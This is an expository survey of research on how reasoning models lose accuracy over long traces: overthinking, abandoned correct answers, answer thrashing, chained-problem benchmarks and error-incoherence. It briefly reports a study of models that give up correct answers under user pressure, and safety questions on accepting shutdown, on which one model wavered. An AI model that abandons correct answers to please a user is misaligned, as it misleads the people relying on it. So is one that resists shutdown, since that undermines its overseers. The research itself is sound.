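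Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model from 2025. They placed an AIME problem between the earlier remark and the point where the model should act on it, and kept the model's full trace in the conversation. The model acted on the remark about 76% of the time after traces of around 3,000 tokens, but only about 40% after traces of around 50,000. The hardest problems produced the longest traces, so the effects of difficulty and length are again hard to separate. Among traces of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model acted on the remark in 47.1% of the 272 cases where it had solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 where it had not. Zhang and colleagues call this difference statistically robust, but it is slightly less than two standard errors.

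The older GPT-4o could often still recall the earlier remark when it failed to act on it. When asked about the remark directly, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens. At that length, it acted on the remark unprompted less than 40% of the time. Explicit requests also make a large difference. In short conversations about changes such as an object being moved, GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder 57.4% of the time when the user had only mentioned the fact, and every time when the user had asked for a warning. MathIF's instructions are all explicit, so TriggerBench is harder in this respect, and its results can't substitute for rerunning MathIF on current models.

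## Correct answers found and then abandoned

A model can lose track of its own results as well as the user's request. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace, the task is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Seatings that differ only by a rotation count as one. The model treats the three as a single block, which leaves six units to arrange, in 5! = 120 ways. The three can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, so the count is 120 × 6 = 720, which is correct.

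The model then tries another method, fixing Pierre's seat, and gets 240. It notes the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Much later it gets 240 again, and then 480. The 240 includes only the seatings in which Pierre sits between the other two. He can also sit at either end of the group, so a complete check would have given 3 × 240 = 720, the model's first answer.

### How DeepSeek-R1 revisits its work

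In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the source of this trace, Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's reasoning into four stages. The model first restates the problem. It then breaks the problem into parts and works towards a first answer. Next, it goes through any number of "reconstruction cycles", in which it reconsiders an assumption or a method, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it settles on an answer. The researchers had GPT-4o label these stages in 400 traces, 100 for each of four kinds of task, and inspected its labels. The opening and closing stages each stayed about the same length across tasks, so the differences in total length came mainly from the reconstruction cycles.

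The first attempt at an answer is usually the longest cycle. Later cycles tend to get shorter, with an occasional longer one in which the model usually tries a new approach. In many of the short cycles, the model returns to an approach it has already examined, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. For example, in one school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. R1 correctly gets 3, then reconsiders three times what "half that much" refers to, reaching 3 each time.

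One measure of rumination is the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats. This share rises with the difficulty of the problem, and there is some evidence that it is higher in wrong traces. The measure is crude because harder problems produce longer traces, and longer texts repeat more phrases anyway.

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, across eight models, more than 90% of reflections after a first candidate answer left that answer unchanged. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

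A model that abandons a right answer probably still has access to it. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems, and then restate the fact. In 15 of the 50 runs, it never stated a fact to recall. In the other 35, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time. Similarly, the model in the round-table trace still compares its new results with the correct answer, 720, but can't tell which answer is right.

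### Accuracy against length

Marjanović and colleagues collected 50 R1 traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, at temperature 1 with a limit of 32,000 tokens. They then sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. The average over all problems showed the same pattern after they rescaled the lengths so that each problem's shortest trace counted as 0 and its longest as 1.

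R1 also multiplied pairs of numbers, with 40 pairs for each digit count and six traces per pair. With up to six digits, it always succeeded, however long it reasoned. With more than 12 digits, it almost always failed. Between 7 and 11 digits, accuracy again rose as the traces got longer, then fell considerably in the longest ones.

The length at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the problem, so no single token limit would suit R1 on every problem. Marjanović and colleagues call the best range of lengths for a given problem its "sweet spot". In further tests, published with the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they also found a sweet spot in Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

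Lee and colleagues report a simpler pattern, in which accuracy falls steadily from the shortest fifth of responses to the longest. Unlike the R1 experiment, this comparison may mix easy and hard problems, so difficulty could explain much of the decline.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy is low on the longest traces. R1 may pursue a wrong approach until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it during a check, and finish with a different one. Both produce a long trace with a wrong answer. The longest group also includes traces that run into the token limit, most of which presumably count as wrong. A plot of accuracy against length therefore can't show how often R1 abandons right answers, and measuring that requires tracking its answer through each trace.

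### Wasted tokens and lost answers

Overthinking means continuing to reason after reaching a sufficient answer, which uses extra tokens or lowers accuracy. Xingyu Chen, Jiahao Xu and colleagues drew attention to it in December 2024 with *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. In their best-known example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solved 2 + 3 thirteen times in a single response.

This waste is also common on harder problems. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compared five models' intermediate answers with their final ones and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) used a stricter test, counting only the reasoning after the answer stopped changing. This made up 65% to 67% of the reasoning in traces that ended correctly and 59% in traces that ended wrongly, so models also spend a long time checking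 wrong answers without changing them.

*TRACES* (2026) found that in traces that end correctly, the right answer appears, on average, within the first third of the steps. The steps before that point mostly build the solution, and later steps mostly evaluate it. Some of this evaluation has a purpose when the model writes it, because the model can't tell without the answer key that it could stop.

Still, R1 needed much less reasoning than it wrote on easy problems. On GSM8K, it wrote an average of 1,388 tokens of reasoning per problem. Marjanović and colleagues could cut nearly half of these tokens, by stopping the reasoning early and asking for an answer, without substantially reducing accuracy.

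Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate this waste from lost accuracy. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks and, like Datta and colleagues, force an answer after each one, here by appending the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the beginning of an answer. Let A(i) be the answer after step i, with A(0) the answer before any reasoning, and let y be the correct answer. If the trace has N steps and t is the first point at which A(t) = y, there are two possibilities:

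- A(N) = y. The model keeps or regains the right answer, and the reasoning after step t is "verbose overthinking".
- A(N) ≠ y. The model ends with a wrong answer after having had the right one, which is "harmful overthinking".

The classification depends only on the first right answer and the final answer, so a model that drops the right answer halfway and later recovers it counts as verbose.

### The balance of gains and losses

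Caldarella and colleagues' measurements can be used to work out whether reasoning helps on balance. The table gives percentages of all questions for two models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on GPQA and the 2025 AIME. The second column of figures is the share of questions ever answered correctly minus the published accuracy without reasoning.

| Model and test | Right before any reasoning | First right later | Right at some point, wrong at the end | Right at the end |
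|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 40.9 | 22.1 | 55.8 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 47.4 | 20.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 61.1 | 33.3 | 38.9 |

Reasoning helped on balance in all four cases, but the losses were large. On GPQA, it brought Qwen3 to the right answer on another 40.9% of questions. On 22.1%, Qwen3 had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one, which left a net gain of 18.8 percentage points. Qwen3 had the right answer at some point on 77.9% of questions and lost it on 28% of those (22.1 / 77.9).

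The figures in the AIME rows are rough. A score of 25.0% can't come from one attempt at each of the exam's 30 problems, because 25% of 30 is 7.5. Qwen3's four figures are consistent with a sample of only 12.

Luck also inflates both the gains and the losses. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a guess is right a quarter of the time, and Qwen3's traces averaged more than 125 steps. If the forced answer moves around among the options, it will probably hit the right one eventually. If the model guesses correctly at step 10 and drops the guess at step 11, the question adds one to both the gains and the losses, although the model never solved it. The net gain doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the answers at the start and the end.

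Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation. Lucky guesses should be rarer on free-form questions, which have many more possible answers. But on tests with images, which make up most of their study, they found harmful overthinking in 24% of solved free-form questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice questions. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the free-form questions may be harder. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) found that when a model ended an AIME problem with a wrong answer, its intermediate answers often jumped between many values. The right one sometimes appeared only sporadically, which hardly counts as finding a solution and then abandoning it.

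A judging model, Qwen3.6-35B, examined 4,842 traces from the image tests to see what went wrong after the last correct answer. Most errors were faulty logic or misreadings of the image, and calculation errors were never the largest group. In one example, the question is which population would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. The tested model correctly answers krill, then switches to herring, although it explains that herring would increase.

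Stopping each trace at the first right answer would eliminate these losses, but that requires knowing the answer. A practical rule is to stop when the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. When Caldarella and colleagues required five unchanged steps, average length on the image tests fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. When they required only two, length fell to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%. The rule evidently prevented more changes from wrong answers to right ones than from right to wrong.

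The reported rise in harmful overthinking under the five-step rule, from 10.1% to 18.4%, is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Accuracy plus the harmful overthinking rate should equal the share of questions answered correctly at any point in the trace. That sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7%, but cutting a trace short can't increase this share.

Whether further checking pays depends partly on how often the model is already right. Suppose a share a of its answers is right before the check. If the check spoils a share d of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, accuracy changes by

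(1 − a) · r − a · d

If 90% of a model's answers are right and checking makes 2% of those wrong, accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points unless checking also corrects some wrong answers. It would have to correct 18% of them to make up the loss. If only 40% of the answers are right, the same 2% rate lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and correcting 1.3% of the wrong answers is enough. Checking therefore has the least room to improve accuracy on easy problems, yet *First Try Matters* reports that models reflect more on easier problems than on difficult ones.

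### Making a model continue

Experimenters can test whether extra reasoning corrects more answers than it spoils if they prevent a model from stopping. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did this in *s1* (2025) by adding "Wait" whenever their 32-billion-parameter model tried to end its reasoning. In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then corrects the count to three after "Wait" is added. Fu and colleagues later used the same method in their study of forgotten instructions.

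Forcing the model to continue by adding "Wait" raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. That is only two more correct answers out of 30, which is weak evidence of a general benefit. The gains levelled off after repeated extensions, and the researchers warn that extending the trace too often can send the model into a loop. The method adds "Wait" whether the model's answer is right or wrong, so it casts as much doubt on correct answers as on mistakes the model could fix.

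More reasoning can also lower accuracy on questions that look trivial. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks to produce this effect. In one, the model has to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, but the question includes an irrelevant probability about their varieties. The longer the Claude models of the time reasoned, the more such details distracted them. OpenAI's o-series models were less distracted, but tended to treat a simple question as a famous problem that it resembled. Because the researchers designed the tasks to make longer reasoning do harm, the results can't show how often it does so in ordinary use.

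### Moving on too soon

A model can also leave a good approach before it has produced an answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025). They found that models switched approaches more often in wrong responses to hard problems, and that many wrong responses contained a promising start that the model had dropped. Their method temporarily lowers the probability of words that introduce a switch, such as "alternatively", so that the model stays with each approach longer. They report that this improved accuracy on hard problems without further training.

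Underthinking and overthinking can occur in the same trace. In the round-table trace, the model keeps returning to 240, but it also proposes a new formula and drops it in the next sentence. A limit on total length would not make the model explore that formula properly, and a penalty on switching might keep it on the faulty method for longer. A developer therefore can't tell from a trace's length alone which of the two problems needs fixing.

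Frequent switching may be a symptom of difficulty as well as a cause of failure, since a model may keep switching because none of its approaches works. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) used features of 500 traces from five open models to predict whether the answer was right, and found that a high share of exploratory text was a strong sign of a wrong answer. Here too, the models may have failed to settle on good ideas, or they may never have produced any.

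The timing of a model's backtracking seems to be more informative than whether it backtracks at all, since a model that is still backtracking near the end of a trace is more likely to be wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found backtracking, by one of its measures, in nearly all traces on the 2024 AIME, including at least 93% of the correct ones. It typically began after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. In the final part of the trace, the probability of backtracking was under 2% for correct traces and nearly 10% for wrong ones.

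Models also back away from conclusions more often in incorrect traces. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) classified stretches of reasoning as reflection, exploration or certainty. In incorrect reasoning, certainty gave way to reflection about 51% of the time, roughly twice the rate in correct reasoning. This shift can happen when a model abandons a right answer, but also when it rightly doubts a wrong one.

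*AbductionBench* tests models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Unresolved contradictions were more common in incorrect traces from the first steps, before the model had committed to an explanation. Around the middle, the incorrect traces also contained more backtracking and more expressions of uncertainty. Some late changes of answer may therefore come from problems that were present from the start.

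### Answer thrashing

In all these cases, the model has at least some argument for its new answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a stranger failure, in which the model works out one answer but keeps writing another. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and observed it while training both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In the published example, the model has to find the area S of a triangle and reaches the equation −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model does this calculation correctly several times, but each time it then writes 48. It comments on the mistake ("I keep writing 48 by accident") and then makes it again. The final response correctly derives S = 24 but gives the area as 48 cm² on the next line.

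Anthropic attributes this to the training data, which contained the wrong answer to the problem. Training had rewarded the model more for writing 48, so the model learned an answer that its own calculation contradicted. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect labels.

Two methods for examining the model's internal values support this account. The first traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, and it linked the "48" to a feature that promotes writing that number and was already active while the model processed the problem statement. The second uses a language model to describe internal values in words. For a token in the problem statement, the description was "the standard answer is 48".

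Answer thrashing can therefore occur in a short trace. The wrong answer was available before the model had written any reasoning, so the conflict could arise as soon as the calculation gave 24. By contrast, R1's competing answers to the round-table problem came from different derivations within the trace.

Thrashing appears to be rare. Anthropic did not see it in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, a feature associated with panic was active in an estimated 0.5% of reinforcement-learning episodes. That figure is not the rate of thrashing, since the feature was also active in many long traces that showed no sign of distress.

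Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview also covers this behaviour. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarises that part of the card, estimates the frequency at about 0.01% of transcripts and says that thrashing was about 70% less frequent than in Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 0.03%, or one transcript in 3,000. The model usually recovered eventually, but it occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer.

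In a coding example from Mythos Preview, the model tries to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly produces "UseFieldNameByDefault". A wrong answer label is a less obvious explanation here, because the error is in a name within a program and not in a final answer. Perhaps training had made the second name much more familiar in that context.

A wrong answer in the text can also influence what follows. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested models on correct worked solutions in which the answer in the last sentence had been replaced with a wrong one. The models mostly adopted the wrong answer, even though they could often calculate the right one from the steps when no answer was stated. On school mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini, a small model, was right 33% of the time when the solution ended with the right answer. When the solution ended with a wrong answer, the model was never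 right and gave the planted answer 47% of the time. This resembles self-conditioning and may help prolong thrashing, since each mistaken "48" adds another wrong answer to the context.

A model may also reason its way to the right answer but give a different one because of the user. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies what happens when someone repeatedly pressures a model to change a correct answer. For the first round in which the model gives in, the paper checks whether the trace still concludes in favour of the right answer. If it does, the paper calls the result "unfaithful capitulation". Since the reasoning still reaches the right answer, making the trace shorter or longer is not an obvious remedy.

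## Problems that need tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning

In the round-table trace, DeepSeek-R1 had the right answer early and didn't need most of what it wrote afterwards. To test how well models reason when a long trace is unavoidable, researchers need problems with no short solution. *LongCoT* (Motwani et al., 2026) presents 2,500 such problems, designed by experts in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short to state and its answer is easy to check, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

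When the benchmark was released in April 2026, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 9.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 6.1%. Both models now have successors, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

The steps of a LongCoT problem form a graph, in which one result may feed into several later steps. An invented miniature shows the idea:

1. Let a be the number of primes below 30.
2. Let b be the remainder when 3ᵃ is divided by 7.
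3. Let c be the number of divisors of 6a.
4. Find b · c + a.

The results are a = 10, b = 4 and c = 12, so the answer is 58. A model that forgets the prime number 2 gets a = 9, which changes b to 6, c to 8 and the answer to 57. The last step uses a again, after the model has computed b and c. In a running sum, by contrast, each step uses only the latest total and the next number.

Frontier models can handle each step of a LongCoT problem on its own, so Motwani and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the reasoning. But a model that can do a step may still occasionally get it wrong. By the horizon formula's arithmetic, a model that gets 97.7% of steps right would solve 9.8% of 100-step problems. It would score about the same with 89% accuracy on 20-step problems or 99.5% on 500-step problems. A low score therefore doesn't show that models reason worse as the trace grows. To show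 that, one has to compare the score with the model's success on the separate parts.

### A chain of contest problems

*R-Horizon* (2025) makes this comparison by joining existing problems. The researchers take a number that a problem can't be solved without and replace it with a variable, which the model has to calculate from its previous answer. If the original number is m and the correct previous answer is a, the model must add m − a to its own answer. One of their chains has four problems:

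1. Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For how many n up to 2,024 can Bob always win? He can when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5, which gives 404 + 405 = 809.
2. Subtract 805 to get 4. Aya's 9-kilometre walk, with a coffee stop, takes 4 hours at s kilometres per hour, and 2 hours 24 minutes at s + 2. How many minutes does it take at s + ½? The equations give s = 2.5 and a stop of 24 minutes, so the answer is 180 + 24 = 204.
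3. Subtract 150 to get 54. Find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with surface area 54 and volume 23. Its squared radius is 657/64, and the answer is the sum of the two numbers, 721.
4. Subtract 720 to get 1. Let ω be a 13th root of unity other than 1, and find the last three digits of a certain product of its powers. The product is 8,321, so the answer is 321.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on single problems got 809 for the first problem after 3,154 tokens. When it restated the second problem, it left out the 4 hours, a condition it needed to solve the equations. It worked on them for about 10,900 tokens before assuming the answer was 100. For the third problem it added 809 and 100, and it never attempted the fourth.

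The last problem in the chain depends only weakly on the third answer. It involves a 13th root of unity, which is a number whose 13th power is 1, and the third answer is needed only to exclude 1 itself. A model with a wrong third answer could easily still use the other roots and get the correct result, 321. The researchers found that models often answered the last problem correctly after getting an earlier one wrong. They suspect that the models had seen the problems in training, but weak dependence between problems could be another reason.

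### Worse than separate errors would predict

If a model's errors on the problems in a chain were independent, its chance of solving the whole chain would be the product of its chances of solving each problem. *R-Horizon* calculates this product from the pass rates of the individual problems. The table gives a rougher estimate, which is the model's average accuracy on single problems raised to the power of the number of problems in the chain.

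| Model and test | Single problems | Problems in chain | Expected from independent errors | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

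In four of the five rows, the models did much worse than they would have if errors were independent. The exception is Qwen3-235B-Thinking on AIME 2024, where the shortfall is only about three percentage points. The model may be more familiar with the older exam, but each exam has only 30 chains, so a few unusual ones could change the result a lot.

A chain counts as solved only if every answer is right, so passing on a wrong answer can't lower the score further. Even so, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did clearly worse on linked problems than on unrelated problems listed in one prompt, where its score was already below the prediction. Models rarely made mistakes in calculating a link. More often, they failed at one of the problems, and as chains got longer they frequently stopped after answering only some of them. A grader might mistake a lost link, as in the Aya problem, for an ordinary reasoning error,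 so lost links could explain part of the difference between linked and unrelated problems.

Accuracy can fall steeply even when problems are not linked. The test listed programming problems together without linking them, because linking them would have required running code, yet accuracy fell faster than it did in mathematics.

The researchers also found that as chains got longer, the typical position of errors settled at 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 8,000 to 10,000 for the 32-billion-parameter version. They interpret these ranges as limits on how long each model can reason effectively. But a constant chance of error per token would also give the first error a stable average position in long chains, so this result alone doesn't establish a limit. The gap between expected and measured accuracy is better evidence of one.

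### Too many tokens on the first problems

The models tended to use more tokens on early problems than on later ones, and even DeepSeek-R1 did not divide its tokens well. When the hard problems came first, DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter distillation solved more chains, perhaps because the hard problems then got more of the tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit.

Models rarely went back to check earlier answers. They reflected more often as chains got longer, but on more than half of the individual problems they never reflected on anything beyond the current problem. This matters because an odd value in the third problem of a chain may be the only sign of a mistake in the first.

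To see whether training could improve this, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rewarding only the final answer of each chain.

| Further training | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, chains of 2 | MATH-500, single | MATH-500, chains of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 16.4% | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of 2 | 65.4% | 34.1% | 95.4% | 21.4% |
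| Chains of 4 | 62.9% | 34.8% | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems improved the model's results on them but hardly changed its results on chains. Training on chains of four raised accuracy on MATH-500 chains of eight from 11.8% to 50.6%, but accuracy on single problems by only one point. If errors were independent, accuracy on the chains of eight would be about 64% after this training, so the gap between expected and actual accuracy shrank from 47 percentage points to about 14.

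Much of this model's trouble with long chains therefore came from its training, not from a fixed limit of the network. After training on chains, it wrote less per problem, divided its tokens more evenly, and looked back at earlier problems more often. In the four-problem example, it solved all four in 9,336 tokens, fewer than the other version had wasted on Aya's walk. Rewarding the model only when every answer was right helped a little more. After training on chains of two, accuracy on AIME 2024 pairs was 38.8% with this reward and 34.1% without it. The experiment covers one small model, and it isn't clear how much a larger model would gain.

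### When the token budget is too small

An unfinished trace counts as a failure on these tests, so a model that runs out of tokens can appear to reason badly. *R-Horizon* gave most models a limit of 64,000 tokens and recorded cut-off traces as a separate type of error. The same problem had come up in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where models had to write out long lists of moves.

In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) deliberately set tasks that would exceed any current token budget if the model worked through every step. The model receives a programming problem with a specific input and has to find the output by reasoning alone. To estimate the reasoning required, the researchers run a correct program on the same input, count the lines it executes, and assume at least 10 tokens of reasoning per line. The table shows the resulting token estimates.

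| Level | Median lines executed | Tokens at 10 per line | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o (no reasoning first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,197 | 12,000 | 84.2% | 66.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 30,683 | 307,000 | 48.3% | 29.1% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 183,628 | 1.8 million | 27.8% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

Accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Independent errors would produce a much steeper decline. GPT-5 scored 84.2% on typical Level 1 tasks and 48.3% on typical Level 2 tasks. If its Level 1 score came from a constant error rate per line, it would solve only about 1% of typical Level 2 tasks.

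GPT-5 can't have executed 184,000 lines in text, because the trace wouldn't fit in even a million-token context window. Its correct answers at Level 3 must mostly come from shorter methods or good guesses. The researchers tried to exclude such shortcuts by dropping any problem for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five trial inputs. This removes the easiest cases, but it also removes problems that these two models in particular can solve, so their scores understate their lead over the others. At the highest level, the test probably measures how well a model avoids a long trace more than how well it sustains one.

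Extending Qwen3-8B's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at any level, perhaps because a model that hasn't learned to write useful traces of that length doesn't use the extra space. Increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high raised its Level 3 accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, to 33.6%.

Models also often failed at basic operations within their own reasoning, such as checking whether a number had already appeared there, though they do this kind of search well in long documents.

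### Letting the model use code

LongCoT measures what a model can do in its reasoning trace alone. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, argue that such tests underestimate models by restricting how they can work. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of 500 easier problems, and gave GPT-5.2 a programming environment from which it could also call copies of itself to solve parts of a problem. They call this arrangement a recursive language model.

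| Domain | GPT-5.2 alone | With code and calls to copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% |

The large gains in chess and logic came on problems that a program can solve by search, so they are weak evidence about reasoning. The model did much worse in mathematics and computer science. Zhang and Khattab read the records and found that it often tried to solve a step by brute force until the program crashed or ran out of time. When it did pass a step to a copy of itself, it rarely checked the result.

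They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, study the failures and write advice on dividing up the problems. Adding this advice to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's total to 65.6%. The advice came from runs on the same 500 problems, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Similar advice generally lowered the score when the model had to work in its trace alone. Apparently, knowing how to divide a problem isn't enough if the model must also keep all the parts in order in one long text.

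Tools help more on some puzzles than on others. A search program more than doubled accuracy on the swapping puzzles in *The Deterministic Horizon*, but *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) reports only modest improvements from planning software on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. This is probably because a single miscounted square in the model's description of the warehouse gives the planner the wrong puzzle.

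### How far the chains resemble real work

The links between problems in *R-Horizon* are artificial. The problem about Aya's walk is unrelated to the one about a game with counters, and subtracting 805 only forces the model to solve them in order. In real work, the parts of a task usually concern the same thing, so one part can reveal a mistake in another. For example, a program that doesn't run clearly signals a mistake, but a model that answers 808 instead of 809 gets no such warning because both numbers look reasonable.

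Real dependencies can also be harder to manage than a single number. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 software projects, each a series of 5 to 15 requests that would take hours apiece. The model always builds on its own earlier code, so a poor design decision can cause trouble many steps later. The best model solved 18.5% of the projects, and 38 projects were not solved by any model. On a project of ten requests, a success rate of 84% per request would produce roughly that score, so this result is also compatible with steady performance on each step.

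Long projects with tools can succeed when the goal is precise. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, models must recreate an existing program without access to its source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks. It rebuilt one program, a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, in 14 hours. The researchers estimate that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Some of the original code may have been in the models' training data, and no model completed any of the largest programs. Still, failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, which all-or-nothing scoring would not show.

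## Whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

Pass rates measure how often a model fails, but not whether it fails in the same way each time. Another attempt or a vote may help if the model's answers vary, but not if it gives the same wrong answer every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how errors change as models reason for longer. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and its larger question was whether very capable AI would fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

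### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance is how far the individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and three models each answer it ten times. We can write each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). If y is the list for the correct answer, f the list for one attempt, and f̄ the average of f over all attempts, then

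error = average of |y − f|²

bias² = |y − f̄|²

variance = average of |f̄ − f|²

where |…|² means the sum of the squared differences. The error always equals bias² plus variance.

| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
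| Third | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The first model's error is all bias. The second is wrong just as often but scatters its choices, so a third of its error is variance. (The rest is bias because it never chooses A.) Error-incoherence is the last column, calculated over a whole set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The third model has a tenth of the others' error but by far the highest error-incoherence, so error-incoherence can rise while total error falls.

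The score also doesn't measure whether a trace is coherent. A model that contradicts itself in every trace but always gives B as its final answer would score zero.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version of these formulas, and report that the squared version gives similar results. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option. An unsure model can then give the same probabilities every time, so its uncertainty doesn't count as variance.

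### Longer traces, more varied errors

The tests were GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems that a model has to fix using tools), and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Each model made at least 30 attempts per question. On GPQA and MMLU, each model made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation comes from the examples rather than from chance in the reasoning.

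On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a task's unit tests each attempt passed. For a single test, error-incoherence then equals the pass rate, so a test that passes in nine of ten runs scores 0.9. A high value here means most failures are on tests the model often passes.

Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by the average length of the model's reasoning, or by the number of actions on SWE-bench. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and task. On one safety question about being disconnected, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

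Models reason longer on harder questions, and accuracy was lower in the groups with long reasoning. To hold the question fixed, the researchers split each question's attempts at the median length, then compared all the shorter attempts with all the longer ones. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar.

Error-incoherence can rise while accuracy stays the same because the same number of wrong answers can be spread differently across questions. Suppose a model attempts two questions many times. In its shorter attempts, it always gets the first right and always answers B, wrongly, to the second. In its longer attempts, it gets each question right half the time and wrongly answers B the other half. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

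The split is therefore evidence that longer attempts are less consistent, but not that they fail more often. It could also hide a pattern in which accuracy rises and then falls as attempts get longer, as Marjanović and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1, because the longer half combines moderately long attempts with the very longest.

### Larger models, larger budgets and combined attempts

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B, the largest Qwen3 model they tested, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Trace length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

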